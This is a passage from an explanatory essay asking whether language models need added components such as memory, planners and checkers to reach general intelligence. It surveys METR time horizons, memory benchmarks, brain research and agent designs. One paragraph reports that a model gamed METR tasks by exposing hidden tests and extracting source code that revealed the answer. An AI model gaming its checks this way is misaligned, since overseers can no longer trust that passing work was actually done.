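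Most long tasks are harder to split. A programmer who is debugging a large system can't list the steps beforehand, because each fix may reveal another problem. Meyerson and colleagues have tried to automate the splitting by having some model calls propose ways to divide a task, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the pieces. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but that task has a well-known method and an exact answer, so the results don't show that the approach would work on a legal dispute or a research project.

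Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Two calls that choose the same Hanoi move will match exactly, but two good paragraphs about the same subject almost never will. A programmer could ask a model whether the paragraphs mean the same thing, but that adds another unreliable call. For `people_named`, a vote would help with a name that the model occasionally overlooks. A vote on whether Zeus counts as a person would show only how the model usually answers.

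A verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, can do much more than a vote. If a model finds a valid proof one time in ten and the attempts are independent, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one valid proof, and a proof checker can pick it out. A vote would probably fail, since most attempts are wrong. Ferreira expects a single large model to beat a group of small ones on long chains whose intermediate results nobody can check, because a correcting stage would have nothing to check against, but he did not test this.

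So voting can turn a model that is usually right into a system that is almost always right, but it can't add an ability the model lacks. With a verifier, even a model that is usually wrong can be useful, provided it is sometimes right. For the component view, this means the parts around a language model can provide much of the system's reliability, but the model still has to be capable of each step.

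### How far real tasks fall short

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Its researchers define a task's length as the time human experts take to do it, so a model may need only minutes for a task with a length of two hours. They run models on the same tasks as the experts and fit a curve that gives each model's chance of success at each task length. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives it a 50% and an 80% chance of success. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure, models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes.

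If errors compounded steadily, with the same chance of failure in every minute of a task, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be about one sixty-ninth. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which may be slightly too high. Its 80% horizon is therefore at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a somewhat wider gap than steady compounding would produce.

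Failures aren't spread evenly across tasks, which may limit how much repeated attempts help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how an agent running GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could help with the tasks that had mixed results, but not with those the agent always failed.

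METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although it would matter most to someone chaining many tasks together. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Assuming a steady failure rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the ones it measures, which would mean they are growing quickly too.

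The measurements at the top of the range are also very uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks on that chart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that there are few very long tasks and that researchers often had to guess how long those would take a person. METR's (2026) result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model found ways to expose hidden tests and, in one task, extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Such cheating is a problem for any system that relies on automatic checks, because a model that gets around the checker can pass without doing the work.

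METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week-long figure is presumably the 50% horizon, which METR usually emphasises. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

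METR's standard tasks are tidier than most work because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people whose completion times serve as the human baseline usually had little background on the task. A job that takes such a person a week might take an experienced employee much less time. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

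Figures from inside AI companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

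Naam puts the 80% horizon for this kind of work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. If OpenAI's agents succeed a little under half the time on tasks of two to four hours but reach 80% only at 16 minutes, their 50% horizon is roughly ten times their 80% horizon. It would be only about three times as long if errors compounded at a steady rate.

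The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run its models. Because the agents fail at this code three times in four, running more copies would help only if something other than a vote could identify the successful attempts.

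## What does a language model lack on its own?

Votes and checks can make a model more reliable at things it can already do, but they can't give it new abilities. The component view's first claim is that a language model alone lacks something that general intelligence needs. Researchers have tried to find out what that is by giving models the kinds of tests psychologists give people and comparing models with the human brain.

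### Ten abilities with ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The definition leaves out physical skill. It sets a lower standard than Hassabis's, since few well-educated adults could produce a new theory of physics.

The score for this definition is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many mental tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on another, but not necessarily on a reaction-time test, the two vocabulary tests probably measure one ability and the reaction-time test another. Over a century of this analysis produced a list of broad abilities, each containing several narrower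 ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 of the 100 points, divided among narrower abilities. For long-term memory storage, a system can earn 4 points for forming associations, such as linking a name to a person, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. The scheme describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed list of questions, and graders test the system by hand with the best tests they can find. The lack of a fixed list makes it harder for companies to train their models on the answers, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

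| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning account for 17 of those points, and vision and hearing for another 10. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, and this was GPT-5's only zero. The sample questions for this ability are easy for people. In one, the system has to name a person it met the day before, and in another it has to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it that day.

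A zero doesn't prove a system needs a new kind of part. GPT-4 also got zero for reasoning, and two years later GPT-5 got 7. Storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing. Another 17 are for vision, hearing and speed, which developers might well improve by training better versions of the same kind of model. The scores date from October 2025, so they don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Hendrycks and colleagues thought at the time that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, partly because developers would have to solve continual learning and stop models from making things up. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for avoiding made-up facts, so neither did well at retrieval.

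### How much memory should count

With the ten scores weighted equally, a system could score 90% without being able to store any memories. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out and advise reporting all ten scores, not just the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) goes further and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. His paper is a single-author preprint that he drafted with extensive help from chatbots, but his objection doesn't depend on any data of his own.

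The geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, penalises a zero more heavily than an ordinary average does. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses it, among other averages, to rescore GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's scores for the four kinds of working memory are 100%, 0%, 25% and 50%. Their ordinary average is 43.8%, but the paper gives their geometric mean as 1.9%. The zero must have been replaced with a tiny positive number, because otherwise the geometric mean would be exactly zero.

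This suits tasks that require every ability, but it's a poor measure of progress. A strict geometric mean of the ten scores in the table would be zero for both models, even though GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability and much better on several.

Severe amnesia is a useful comparison. After a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, but he still did well on intelligence tests. Few people would say he lacked general intelligence, though he needed others to look after him for the rest of his life. He also got better with practice at a drawing task he couldn't remember having done, whereas a model with fixed weights can't improve from one conversation to the next. So the zero for memory storage doesn't settle whether a model is intelligent. It is much better evidence that a model needs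 outside support to do what people ordinarily do.

### Why a model doesn't learn on the job

Another of Hendrycks and colleagues' sample tasks is to format a balance sheet to a new standard that the user discussed earlier in the week. Suppose the user explains the standard to an assistant on Monday and asks for the balance sheet on Tuesday.

On Monday the explanation goes into the context window. The model computes each new token from its weights and the text in the window, so it can follow the new standard for the rest of the conversation. But the explanation doesn't change the weights.

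On Tuesday the user starts a new conversation with an empty context window. Unless the harness saved the explanation, the computer has the same inputs as if Monday's conversation had never happened, so that conversation can't help the model do any better.

The obvious remedy is to keep Monday's conversation in the context window, as developers do with whole codebases. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", meaning that people use one of a system's strengths to make up for a weakness. It could make a system seem to have long-term memory when it only has a very large working memory. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in a working week. Long before that, the computer would be processing a lot of irrelevant text for every answer, which is expensive and can make it harder for the model to pick out what matters. Hendrycks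 and colleagues conclude that the method won't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

### Notes, retrieval and fine-tuning

Developers have three common substitutes for continual learning, and each supplies a different part of what is missing.

The simplest approach is for the harness to save notes and put them into later context windows. This would work well for the balance sheet, because the new standard is a set of instructions that can be written down. It works less well for skills that people learn by practice and can't fully put into words, such as chess, where a beginner with a grandmaster's notes is still a beginner. The model or the harness also has to decide in advance what will be useful later, and any details left out of the notes are lost.

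With retrieval, the harness keeps everything and searches it for passages relevant to the current request. This removes the limit on space, but the model benefits only if the search finds the right passage. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, retrieval hides two separate weaknesses. Models can't reliably recall the facts already in their weights, and they have no lasting record of their own experience that they can update. A search tool helps with both, but it returns only text, so an agent that has debugged a hundred similar programs can look up what it did each time without having become better at debugging.

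Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, is the only one of the three that changes the weights. It can improve skills as well as add facts, but it requires a separate training run with suitable examples, and its effects are hard to contain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new US president. A person can update what they know after hearing one sentence, but developers have to change the model's answer to "Who is the president?" and also get it to treat the previous president as a former one, while leaving thousands of unrelated facts unchanged.

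Training on new material can also damage what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers this "totally curable", according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He points to ideas he shares with Javed, his former student, that underlie an algorithm called continual backprop. Both also argue that no amount of training before release can be enough, because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must constantly update its approximations of it.

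Sutton estimates that language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence. It's hard to see how anyone could measure that. He and Javed would also benefit if people believed them, since they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Their argument about complexity is stronger than the estimate. It applies to any system that stops learning, however large its training set.

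Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an intermediate remedy, a module that continually adjusts the model's weights to take in new experiences. Their example is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the original ones. Whether such a system would support the component view depends on what counts as part of the language model. The adapter is an added part, but it changes what the network computes, so one could equally call the result a better language model.

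### What DeepMind's researchers say is missing

Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that putting a user's data into the context window wasn't enough, and that ideally the model itself would change over time. He described Personal Intelligence, a feature Google had just released, as baby steps in that direction, but said nobody had worked out the deeper technique yet. He also wanted systems to store only what is important, as the brain does.

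He thinks the best earlier work on the problem is DeepMind's own work on programs such as AlphaZero, which learned board games from scratch. He would like to combine those methods with large foundation models. He admits that games are much easier than the real world. The result of a game gives the program a clear signal to learn from, but an assistant that formats a balance sheet may never receive a signal about whether it did so correctly.

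The following month, at a summit in New Delhi, Hassabis described today's models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). He named two other obstacles. Models can pursue short-term goals but plan poorly over long periods, and their abilities are so uneven that they can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make elementary mistakes. He expected AGI in five to eight years.

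According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, similarly said around the time of the company's 2026 I/O conference that today's models still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. But he said he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. At the conference, Hassabis said that AGI was possible within five years.

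The claim about "real breakthroughs" is hard to test. The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI reported in September might count as one, although Hassabis also wants models to come up with the right questions and hypotheses, which he considers harder than solving a conjecture. The claim about learning from experience is more specific, and it fits both the zero for storage and the way models work. Hassabis and Vinyals work for the same company, so their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one opinion, but a company that sells models has little reason to invent a flaw in them.

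The flaw's implications for the component view are less clear. If DeepMind built a model whose weights changed usefully while people used it, that model would have the missing ability without any added part. The flaw is therefore good evidence that present language models aren't enough on their own, but not that every future one will need a separate memory. Hassabis leaves open whether foundation models will be the only component.

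### Language and thought in the brain

Brain research offers a more general argument that a language model can't be a whole mind. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, for instance by writing "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" and not "is asleep", even though "bedroom" is singular and closer to the verb. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which takes reasoning, factual knowledge, understanding other people and keeping track of a situation.

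In people, language and reasoning depend on different parts of the brain. Brain scans show a network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences. It doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code, listen to music or think about what someone else believes. Logic and mathematics involve a different set of areas, even when the problem is in words.

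Scans show only which areas are active, so studies of patients are important too. People with global aphasia, usually after a stroke, lose nearly all their ability to produce or understand language. Some of them can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations. If thought depended on the language network, they should have lost these abilities too. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, can still speak but lose knowledge about the world, such as the fact that pumpkins are usually orange. They fail tests of this knowledge even when the tests use pictures instead of words.

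The brain handles language in one network and reasoning in others. One might argue from this that a language model does the work of the language network and so can be only one part of a complete mind. Mahowald and colleagues call it a speculation that models would need or benefit from separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence, but they expect progress to come from combining language models with other models that represent abstract knowledge and support complex reasoning.

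### Does the comparison with the brain work?

The weak step is the claim that the language model does the work of the language network. There is some evidence for it, since researchers can use a language model's internal activity to predict how a person's language network will respond to a new sentence. But this shows only that the model contains something like what the language network computes, and the model could contain much more.

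The name "language model" describes what developers train the model on rather than what it ends up learning. The training text includes worked mathematics, legal arguments, computer programs and novels in which characters deceive each other. Grammar is enough to predict that a number comes after "17 × 24 =", but not that the number is 408. Mahowald and colleagues agree that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of functional competence, and they note that language also helps children form new concepts.

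Mahowald and colleagues' evidence that models fell short is now out of date. They cited GPT-3's trouble with three-digit addition and GPT-4's trouble with large numbers, but by 2025 GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Mahowald and colleagues were writing mainly about what models learn from predicting the next word, and developers have since added a lot of other training. That supports their doubts about next-word prediction, but not the idea that developers have to attach a separate reasoning system.

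*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) disputes this reading of the brain evidence. Even if language and other thought use different circuits, they may not develop separately, and language may influence thinking in ways that tests of aphasia patients don't detect. An adult who loses language after a stroke has already used it for decades to learn about the world. The patients show that someone can reason without a working language network, but not that they could have learned to reason as well without ever having had one.

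Mahowald and colleagues also describe two ways for a system to be modular. Engineers can build the modules in, by connecting a language model to a separate memory or calculator, or specialised parts can emerge inside a single network during training. Emergent modules would fit the comparison with the brain, but they would count against the component view, because all the parts would be inside the language model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines whether the two kinds of mechanism are separate inside existing models. It argues that if training hasn't separated them, developers may need new architectures or training methods that do.

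### A workspace inside the model

The most detailed evidence about what emerges inside a model comes from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which draws on an idea from neuroscience called the global workspace. The paper notes that while you read a sentence, your brain adjusts your posture and controls your breathing without your noticing, whereas you can describe and control a plan about where to go shopping. According to the theory, information that you can describe and control has entered a shared workspace, where many specialised processes in the brain can use it.

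*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for something similar in Claude. A model turns its input into long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers measured how small changes to these numbers at each layer would affect the model's chance of producing any given token, immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gave them a pattern for each token, which they could look for inside the model even when it didn't output that token. They call the set of these patterns the J-space.

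When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 without writing down the intermediate results, 21 and 42. The patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became the strongest at successively later layers, in the order a person would calculate them.

To test whether the model actually uses these patterns, the team swapped one for another. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the team replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The model evidently had the information about the language in more than one form, and only the questions that required a report or an inference depended on the J-space.

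Swapping one country, month, animal or number for another produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the strength of the change. Some failures may have occurred because the method can find only concepts named by a single token. In another test, of 90 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, the team divided the model's representation of that step into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it produced the expected answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest.

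Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position in the text, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, identifying a text's sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions from a broad exam. With the heaviest suppression, its accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell to near zero. It also did much worse at analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets.

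The ablation seems to separate routine processing from the kind that requires a model to work something out and hold on to it, and both kinds include language. This division resembles the one Mahowald and colleagues described between a fluent language system and reasoning, but it doesn't match it. The model could still answer exam questions, even though knowledge of facts belongs to functional competence, and it got worse at translation and sonnets, which are among the most linguistic tasks.

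The model developed this structure in training, without anyone designing it. This matters for the component view because a system that did only the work of the brain's language network would not need internal patterns that carry the intermediate steps of arithmetic. The brain evidence is therefore a poor reason to think that reasoning has to come from outside the model, though it would be a better one if researchers had found that models were only fluent.

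The ablation also shows how much the model gains from its own output. Under the ablation, Claude did much better on mathematical word problems when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer directly. The written steps could replace some of what the model would otherwise have held in the J-space. It therefore matters that a language model "alone" still has its context window, because without it the model would have to do all its reasoning between one token and the next.

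Anthropic studied its own models and also invited the best-known outside assessment, as its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is by two neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, so they have an interest in seeing it confirmed. But they also proposed new tests, and one result is hard to explain if the J-space only prepares the next word. Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country or a different one. Suppressing the pattern for France in the early part of the workspace barely affected Claude's ability to say "France" when asked for the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one.

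Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the brain. The brain keeps information in its workspace active through loops between regions, whereas a language model's layers run once, in order, for each token. They think the model may partly make up for the lack of loops, because each token it produces becomes input for the next. The model's workspace also has no separate units, because its patterns are spread over the same units that handle routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found self-contained modules in the rest of the model.

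For the component view, the most important difference is lasting memory, which better reasoning wouldn't provide. A conversation changes the connections in a person's brain but not the long-term connections in Claude, so, as Dehaene and Naccache point out, the model has no lasting memory of events. The workspace can hold the number 21 until the model uses it to reach 42, and the context window can hold a whole conversation, but neither carries anything over to the next conversation.

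## What would the rest of the system consist of?

Besides lasting memory, people have proposed adding planners, checking programs, logical reasoners and markets of other AI systems to language models. These designs differ most in how much of the thinking they leave to the model.

The designs are easier to compare on a single task. Suppose two parents in London want to take their toddler to Portugal for a week and spend no more than $4,000, including flights. Any system that plans the trip has to find flights and hotels that exist, fit them to the dates and add up the prices. It also has to allow for needs the parents haven't mentioned, such as a cot in the hotel room.

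Models can still fail badly at this. *TravelEval* (2026) describes a plan in which a version of Google's Gemini gave the total cost as 2,930 yuan, just inside the budget of 3,000. The items added up to 5,420 yuan, and the flights alone cost 4,000.

### A planner that asks the model what would happen

*Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020) proposed one of the earliest designs, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3. Gao granted that GPT-3 was not a general intelligence, since it had no memory of past interactions and couldn't pursue goals. But Gao argued that once a model has learned spelling and grammar, it can get better at predicting text only by getting logic, people and events right too. A good enough language model would therefore contain a world model, and a planning program could use that world model by asking the language model questions in English.

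For the trip to Portugal, the planner would prompt the model for first steps the parents could take, such as flying to Lisbon or flying to Faro. It would then prompt the model for what would probably happen next and what they could do after that, until it had a complete imaginary trip. Finally, it would have the model rate the trip and estimate its cost. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, repeats this process many times and spends more time on the branches that have turned out well so far. The planner would pick the first step with the best results, and the model would break it into smaller steps, such as comparing fares on a particular website. Other software would turn web pages into text for the model and turn the model's output into code or key presses.

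Nearly all the intelligence in this design is in the model, because the search program knows nothing about Portugal. But a search can magnify the model's mistakes. Suppose the planner considers 100 trips that each actually cost $4,200, and the model's estimates are typically off by 10% in either direction. A planner looking for the cheapest trip will pick the one the model has underpriced most, probably at around $3,150. The parents would then find that they couldn't afford it.

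Gao called the design more of a thought experiment than a forecast, and said the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would have better world models. The design would have failed if larger models had kept getting better at writing prose but not at predicting events.

### The agent loop

An agent that can look up a fare doesn't have to imagine it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general plan for agents that act, observe the result and act again. The plan comes from cognitive architectures, an older kind of AI program with separate parts for perception, memory and planning. Those programs ran on if-then rules, such as "if the temperature is below 70°F, turn on the furnace." Programmers had to write many of the rules in advance, and the rules worked only in situations that could be described in logic. Sumers and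 colleagues suggest that a language model can replace the rules, since it has learned from text what is likely to follow what.

Their design has four kinds of memory:

- Working memory holds what the agent needs now, such as the parents' request, the money left and the latest search results. The harness keeps it between model calls and copies the relevant parts into the context window.
- Episodic memory records past events, for example that the family missed a 6 a.m. flight last year.
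- Semantic memory contains facts about the world, such as which Portuguese airports are near a beach.
- Procedural memory covers how to do things. Some of it is in the model's weights and some is in the agent's code, such as a function that searches an airline's website.

The agent's actions are either external or internal. External actions affect or consult something outside the agent, such as a website, a person or a robot's surroundings. There are three kinds of internal action. Retrieval copies something from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning uses the model to process the contents of working memory, and learning writes something to long-term memory.

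A decision cycle puts these together. The agent uses retrieval and reasoning to propose actions, evaluate them and select one. It then carries out that action, adds what it observes to working memory and starts again. When planning the trip, the harness might retrieve the note about the missed flight. The model proposes searching for afternoon flights to Lisbon or to Faro and rates Faro higher because it is closer to the beaches. The harness runs the search, finds seats for $900 and records that $3,100 is left for everything else. At the end, the agent might record that the family needs a cot, so it doesn't have to work this out again next year.

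It isn't always obvious which parts belong to the agent. Sumers and colleagues suggest deciding by who controls them. An airline's database is outside the agent because the airline can change the fares, but a private copy that only the agent can edit counts as part of its memory.

Many agents of the time had only some of these parts. ReAct, a simple and influential agent, could not write to long-term memory and proposed one action at a time without comparing alternatives. Voyager, which played the video game Minecraft, could write small programs and save those that worked. Its program for fighting a zombie could call another that made a stone sword. Abelson and Sussman described this kind of abstraction, but Voyager named and stored the compound procedures itself.

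The model still supplies most of the intelligence in this design. Sumers and colleagues advise using code sparingly, to make up for particular weaknesses in the model. For example, a tree search can help because a model that produces one token at a time tends not to plan ahead. But the harness controls what information the model gets, so even a good model could plan a bad trip if the retrieval program is poor.

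Sumers and colleagues also write that their design could become unnecessary if a future model kept its whole history in a very long context window and did all the proposing and evaluating there, or did it internally without writing anything down. They thought this unlikely in the near future. If such a model planned the family's tenth trip as well as an agent with separate memories did, nobody would need to build the four memories as separate parts, though they would still describe what happens inside the model. The design would also be in doubt if agents with the memories planned the tenth trip no better than the first.

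### A model that proposes and programs that check

The agent loop lets the model judge its own proposals. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that other programs should do the checking instead, because a language model is good at guessing plans but can neither plan reliably nor tell whether a plan is correct.

In the LLM-Modulo design, the model would write a complete itinerary for the parents. One program would add up the prices, another would confirm that the flights exist, and a third would check that the family has time to get from each place to the next. If any of them found a problem, such as a total of $4,350 when the limit is $4,000, a controller would collect the problems and send them back to the model, which would try again. The model would also translate its plan into the format that each checker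 needs, and it could help experts write the checkers. People would help set up the system and clarify the request, but they wouldn't have to correct each draft.

Another model can check matters such as style, which have no exact standard. Kambhampati and colleagues want exact programs to check correctness, partly because of an experiment with graph colouring, a puzzle in which the solver colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, it did worse than when it gave only one answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. A model may also find a fault without fixing it. In another case from *TravelEval*, a model flagged that the times in its plan made no sense, but the final version still had both days ending at about 1 a.m.

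On standard planning problems, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. When an exact checker gave it up to 15 rounds of feedback, its success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, and to 70% in a delivery puzzle. Its success rate was only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects, because it rarely proposed a sensible plan.

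In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach on travel and scheduling tasks, allowing up to ten rounds. The table shows the share of tasks that two models got right with and without the checkers.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with checkers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
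| Full travel plan within a budget | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Order of cities to visit | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting as many friends as possible | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The checkers helped every time, but they were the tests' own scoring programs, and the models could retry up to ten times using their feedback. A travel company would have to write its own checkers, although Gundawar and colleagues found that ones written by GPT-4-Turbo worked equally well after small corrections. The system also guaranteed that it would never return a plan the checkers had rejected, so when asked for full travel plans, it returned nothing about three times in four. With the checkers, GPT-4o's correct plans for ten-city trips rose from 0 out of 200 to only 6.

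*TriFlow* (2025) got much better results from GPT-4o with a different arrangement, a staged system that retrieves information, drafts a plan and then repairs it. The system got 91.1% of 180 full travel plans right. Gundawar and colleagues also used 180 requests from the same benchmark, but under different conditions, since they put all the information in the prompt. Even so, the surrounding parts probably deserve much of the credit for the gap between 8% and 91%. Some of that credit belongs to the designers, who knew which kinds of constraint the test would check.

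In LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes solutions and the checkers ensure that they are correct. AlphaGeometry divides the work in the same way, as does FunSearch, another Google DeepMind system for mathematics.

### What reasoning models changed

Language models have become much better at planning, which weakens the claim that they can't plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new planning tasks, some of which required moving hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program, which had 30 minutes per task.

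Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models retrieve familiar plans instead of working them out, because the models did much worse when researchers disguised the names in the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks when random strings replaced all the names. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the disguise, so its training may have helped with those. But on the four it didn't recognise, it did nearly as well as it had with the original names.

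Checkers are still useful. Gemini failed 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues used a validation program to find out which plans worked. Their tasks also left out prices and durations, both of which matter for a trip to Portugal under $4,000, and any valid plan counted as a success. If the parents wanted the cheapest possible trip, they would be asking for an optimal plan, and conventional programs are still decisively better at finding those. Conventional programs also run on a single processor core, while the models need large clusters of graphics chips.

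Whether extra planning software helps now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a system that works with PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every problem in three of four sets and over 90% of the fourth, while the model alone did much worse. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without the system. If new models did this well on every kind of planning, including trips with budgets, the propose-and-check design would rest on a wrong assumption about where the ability has to come from, though the checkers would still be an easy precaution.

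Language models cannot yet plan trips reliably. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 15 models as travel agents, using invented flights and hotels so that a program could score every plan exactly. The best model, GPT-5.6, produced a completely correct plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable requests, while the median model did so for 6.6%.

GPT-5.6's failures are a problem for the propose-and-check design. It met each of the other requirements at least 86.7% of the time, but it met travellers' unstated needs on only 46.3% of the tasks where there were any. A program that adds up prices would do little to fix this. The checker would need a rule that toddlers need cots, and if the parents don't mention a cot, the language model is the part of the system most likely to supply that rule. The score may be low partly because Qi and colleagues decided which facilities each type of traveller requires,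 and real parents might be happy with some of the plans that failed.

### One module among equals

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI", would give the model a much smaller role. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, he argues that a language model stores knowledge as a huge collection of special cases, along with weights that determine which ones matter in a given context. It can recombine its training data, but it's poor at forming the abstract ideas that people rely on in new situations. He acknowledges exceptions, such as a network that formed an internal representation of the board after training on moves from the board game Othello, but he notes that this took a lot of repetitive data.

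He claims that improving language models won't work in practice, whatever may be possible in principle. He cites a demonstration that a language model with an external memory can imitate a universal computer, but a system that could compute anything might still need far more computing power than anyone has.

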